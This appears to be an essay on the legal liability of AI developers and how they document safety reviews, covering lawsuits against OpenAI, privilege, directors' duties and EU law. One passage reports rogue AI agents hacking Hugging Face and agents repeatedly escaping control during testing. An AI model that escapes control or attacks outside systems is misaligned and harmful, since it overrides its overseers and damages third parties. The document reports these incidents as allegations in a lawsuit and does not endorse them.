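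Edelson, a law firm representing some of the families suing over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleges that about 12 OpenAI employees had identified the attacker's ChatGPT messages months earlier as showing an imminent risk of serious harm. It says that leadership overruled them and that the company banned the account without telling the police. These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the jury will want to see what reasons the leaders gave at the time. The leaders could have had good reasons, since most people who write violent things to a chatbot never hurt anyone, and reporting them all would cause its own problems. Those reasons will be much more persuasive if someone wrote them down the week the decision was made.

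KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that, in a comparable case, jurors in Los Angeles found on 25 March 2026 that Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube had contributed to a young woman's depression and anxiety, and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70%. Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that the punitive award followed a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta maintains that no single app can explain teenagers' mental health. Although the sum is trivial for both companies, the case was a test for thousands of others.

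Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that the jury relied heavily on internal documents, research and messages, most of them Meta's. Former employee Frances Haugen had earlier disclosed a 2019 presentation in which staff wrote that "we make body image issues worse" for a third of teenage girls. A slide from March 2020 gave a similar figure more carefully, stating that 32% of teenage girls reported that when they already felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The 2019 wording reads like a confession, but evaluators should write the careful version simply because it describes more accurately what the girls reported.

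Meta paid more partly because it had studied its product more, which is a real problem for anyone who wants companies to do this research. But the plaintiff's lawyers also showed the jury strategy documents, including one about bringing in "tweens" to win over teenagers. Research that found harm would have looked quite different alongside records of the company changing its product in response.

### The cases against OpenAI

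No one yet knows how a jury would judge an AI developer's review records. The cases against OpenAI are at an early stage, and the claims below taken from the complaints are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

| Case | Main claim | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI, August 2025 | A defective product and negligence led to the death of a 16-year-old | Coordinated with similar cases in San Francisco; no reported ruling on liability |
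| Estate of Soelberg v. OpenAI, federal court, December 2025 | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | In April 2026 a judge let it continue alongside a state case; liability undecided |
| Florida, June 2026, and eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI made false claims about safety and put children at risk | Nothing reported; separate cases in nine state courts |
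| Wan v. OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT coached a woman with epilepsy off her medication | Nothing yet |
| California v. OpenAI, November 2026 | Unsafe testing was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice | Nothing yet |

The Raine case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with similar lawsuits (Murphy, *Order Re*, 2026) and put all of them on hold until a trial judge was appointed (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen cases to grow to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The new judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August. In December, the families were still arguing over whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take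 Their Fight*, 2026).

Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son, validated his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. A one-week evaluation is not negligent in itself. OpenAI could defend it with a dated test plan that covered self-harm and its reasons for refusing the extra time. If it has neither, the short schedule will look worse.

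The family's most interesting evidence comes from OpenAI's own GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which gave GPT-4o a perfect score for self-harm instructions on single prompts but only 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The family infers in its complaint that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. If so, the family has an argument like the one in *The T.J. Hooper*, because ChatGPT is made for long conversations. However, a test result from 2025 doesn't prove what OpenAI knew in 2024. The conversations in the newer test may also have been harder in other ways, so length alone may not explain the lower score.

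According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations. The same software allegedly gave the last photograph he sent a score of zero. That score could help OpenAI argue that it had no warning that night, or help the family argue that the safeguard didn't work. If no person read the alerts, they are weak evidence that anyone knew about Adam, but good evidence that OpenAI had a warning system whose alerts didn't lead to any intervention.

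OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argues he misused the product and broke its terms of service. The causation argument is serious and may decide many of these cases whatever the review files contain. The misuse argument looks weaker, because a company that tests how its chatbot replies to suicidal users has foreseen that such users will write to it.

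The Wan family's complaint draws on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for model behaviour. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the rules firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice carries less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the stronger safeguard. The comparison is effective, but OpenAI can fairly reply that a flat ban on discussing medication would also stop useful answers. Records showing that somebody weighed the risk of harm against the loss of those answers would help its case.

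The states' cases rest more on what OpenAI told the public. The main charge in the eight October complaints is that the company made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida's attorney general alleges that the company suppressed internal warnings (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). In such cases the review file matters even without an injury, because the states will compare each public claim with the finding behind it.

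In its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state does not plead negligence, but calling the attack foreseeable is much the same argument. The suit relies heavily on OpenAI's own accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported only 27 cases. The larger figure counts losses of control, not attacks, and OpenAI may have counted differently for the two audiences, but it will still need to explain the gap.

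The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident against both named defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000. A court could count differently, but the request for an order to change how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more than the penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants any profits that a court traces to the alleged misconduct.

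### Discovery and legal privilege

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery covers drafts, tickets, test logs and chat messages as well as final reports. The Raine complaint relies mainly on Adam's chat logs, public documents and press reports. It describes OpenAI's internal data "on information and belief", meaning the family thinks the claims are true but can't yet prove them. Discovery should show whether the family is right. The complaint also leaves room to name ten unidentified employees who allegedly took part in decisions to cut testing short, so an employee who signed a risk acceptance could become a defendant.

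That prospect may make people reluctant to sign. California law helps by requiring employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, and a company can also promise in writing to pay for a signatory's legal defence.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant material. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, a federal judge in 2023 let the jury assume that chats Google had failed to keep would have hurt Google's case. OpenAI has faced similar questions in an unrelated trade-secrets dispute with Apple, where a judge called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). Using disappearing messages to discuss a safety finding therefore creates a legal risk as well as a poor record.

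Legal privilege lets a company withhold its requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, from the other side in a lawsuit. American courts also protect material that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. Neither rule covers the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn* (1981). For example, if 14 of a model's 2,000 replies were unsafe, the company can't hide that number by emailing it to a lawyer.

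Routine safety testing is hard to protect from disclosure in a lawsuit because the company would do it anyway. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, although lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have obtained a similar report without a lawsuit. A red-team report written for a release decision has an even weaker claim to protection. A company can also lose the protection by giving privileged material to an outside evaluator or a regulator.

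Some companies have tried to stretch privilege further. In 2025, the judge in the US government's case over Google's advertising technology wrote that Google's misuse of privilege might well deserve a penalty. That year, a District of Columbia judge also ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold messages in which lawyers had advised researchers on limiting their findings about teenagers, because the advice appeared to serve a fraud. Meta disputed this.

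Privilege also makes it harder for a company to prove due care, because the company can't tell a jury that an expert committee approved the launch and then refuse to show what the committee considered. The practical solution is to keep two sets of records. Evaluators and reviewers write the ordinary file, assuming that outsiders will read it. A lawyer writes a separate memo on legal questions, such as whether the company has to report the result, and sends it only to people who need the advice.

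### The temptation to write less

Executives could easily conclude from the Meta verdict that they should stop commissioning research or discuss bad results only by phone. That reasoning has some merit, because punitive damages depend on what the company actually knew, and a plaintiff with no documents has a much harder case. Jurors can also be shown a junior employee's careless sentence without any of the discussion that followed it.

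Avoiding written records still has serious drawbacks. Ordinary negligence covers what the company should have known, so having no records removes one kind of evidence but not the liability. Witnesses remember meetings, and some leave the company and talk. The EU Code and California's SB 53 require some of the records anyway. Engineers also can't fix a failure that nobody wrote down. For a company that sells to hundreds of millions of people, the extra injuries would probably cost more than the documents would, though a manager who expects to leave within two years may still prefer to keep no records.

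Companies can get most of the legal benefit of secrecy by writing findings more carefully instead. Evaluators can report what they saw, how often, and how sure they are, and leave words such as "negligent" or "illegal" to the lawyers. If somebody writes "this will kill people", the worst response is to delete it. A reviewer should reply on the record with what the evidence supports, even if that means agreeing.

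Legislators could also encourage candour by keeping AI companies' internal reviews out of most lawsuits. Many American states, including California, do this for hospitals' reviews of medical mistakes so that doctors will speak freely, though patients can still sue and use their medical records. AI developers have no general equivalent. The confidentiality of reports under SB 53 stops the public from requesting them from the state, but it doesn't clearly stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy. A rule like the hospitals' would hide evidence that families now rely on, and companies would be tempted to label everything a protected review. A narrow rule that protected reviewers' opinions but not test results might be acceptable.

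### Directors' duties

Shareholders can also sue a company's directors on its behalf. Most large American companies, including OpenAI's main corporate entities, are incorporated in Delaware. In *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, Delaware courts held that directors breach their duty if they make no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore its reports. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, so bad luck or poor judgement is not enough, and most such cases fail.

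In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, to continue. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received alarming test results and inspection reports over several years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must pass on such reports. The court ruled as it did because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. Managers ran a food safety programme, but the court required the board itself to make some effort to oversee food safety.

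Harm to users is at least as central to a company whose main product is a chatbot as food safety was to Blue Bell. Unlike Blue Bell, OpenAI has a board committee for this risk, its Safety and Security Committee, so a Caremark claim that the board had no oversight system would be hard to win. A claim that directors ignored warnings would depend on what the committee heard and how it responded. If staff warned it in early July about agents escaping from tests and it did nothing, the directors could face liability. If managers never told the committee, shareholders could sue the managers instead, since a Delaware court held in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that executives have oversight duties too.

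Shareholders can inspect company records before they sue, and a 2025 change in Delaware law limits them mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Minutes should therefore be detailed enough that directors don't have to prove from memory what they discussed. For example, useful minutes would record that the committee saw a failure rate of 0.7% against a limit of 1%, asked about users under 18, and required a second test by a given date, not just that it "discussed safety".

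### Defences in statutes

Some laws give a company a legal defence if it has a review process. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. To use this defence, the company therefore needs both the framework and a record of the discovery. Discovering the violation through red-teaming or user feedback also counts.

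The defence is narrow. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company would not break the law if its chatbot gave unsafe replies by mistake, because the law concerns intent. The defence doesn't apply when a family sues for negligence, because that claim isn't brought under this law, although a jury might still regard compliance with NIST's guidance as a sign of care.

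Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A company that maintained a risk programme and assessed its systems' effects would have been presumed to have taken that care. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and then rewrote it. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, appears to drop the general duty of care and concentrate on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions. A company that based its policy on the 2024 text should check it against the new version, though its existing assessments remain useful evidence in an ordinary discrimination case.

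By contrast, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require an injured person to prove carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, which can include medically recognised harm to mental health. The company can't avoid liability by proving that it was careful, so even a perfect review file would not protect the company behind the invented chatbot if a court found the chatbot less safe than people are entitled to expect.

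A company's review records still matter because a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence if the injured person makes a plausible case, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company that keeps poor records on a complicated model could therefore lose a case it would have won with good ones.

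A company can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the science at the time of release, though individual countries can exclude this defence. The company's own knowledge is not the standard, but an internal finding that describes the defect would defeat the argument. The company also stays responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. If a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on another company's model, an injured customer may be able to sue both, and each would want the other's review records.

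### What a sound file contains

A review file should let someone who took no part in the decision follow it from testing through launch and afterwards. For the hypothetical chatbot, that might take ten pages and links to the data.

| Entry | What it helps to show | Sign that somebody added it later |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan and pass mark | The company chose its standard before it knew the score | The pass mark sits just on the convenient side of the result |
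| Every run, with version and settings | The test covered the product that people used | Only the best run survives, or the version differs from the one released |
| Estimate of harm in real use | Reviewers thought about the number of people at risk | The estimate uses user numbers from after the launch |
| Options considered, including delay | The company weighed alternatives | The file discusses only the option it took |
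| Objections and replies | Reviewers could disagree, and somebody answered them | Nobody objects to anything, or the replies postdate a complaint |
| Decision, name, reasons and conditions | A person with authority accepted the remaining risk | The signature is later than the first use |
| Follow-up | The company did what it had promised | Somebody closed every condition on the same afternoon |

Companies most often leave out detail when they record their reasons. "Risk accepted, benefits outweigh harms" would fit any launch. A better entry might record that the new version fails less than half as often as the current one, that a two-week delay would cause more unsafe replies than it prevents, that the head of training will fix questions about methods by 26 March, and that the company will withdraw the version if the failure rate in live use passes 1%. A jury could disagree with that decision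 and still see that somebody had thought about it.

Companies should also decide how long to keep the file. Under the EU directive, people can usually bring claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear. Most developers retire a model much sooner, so the company should keep the prompts, replies and grading rules in a form that people can read without running the model.

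An auditor can find most signs that a review file was assembled later by comparing it with other systems. Documents carry creation dates, and launch software records when users first got a version. A memo written afterwards also tends to reflect later knowledge. It may use a term the company adopted six months later, cite a policy that didn't yet exist, or discuss at length the one danger that ended up in court while passing over a dozen others that looked just as serious at the time.

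People can honestly fill gaps in a review record after a launch if they disclose that the additions came later. For example, an evaluator who discovers in May that nobody recorded the reasons for a March decision can add a note dated May, name the people whose recollections it relies on, and leave the March file unchanged.
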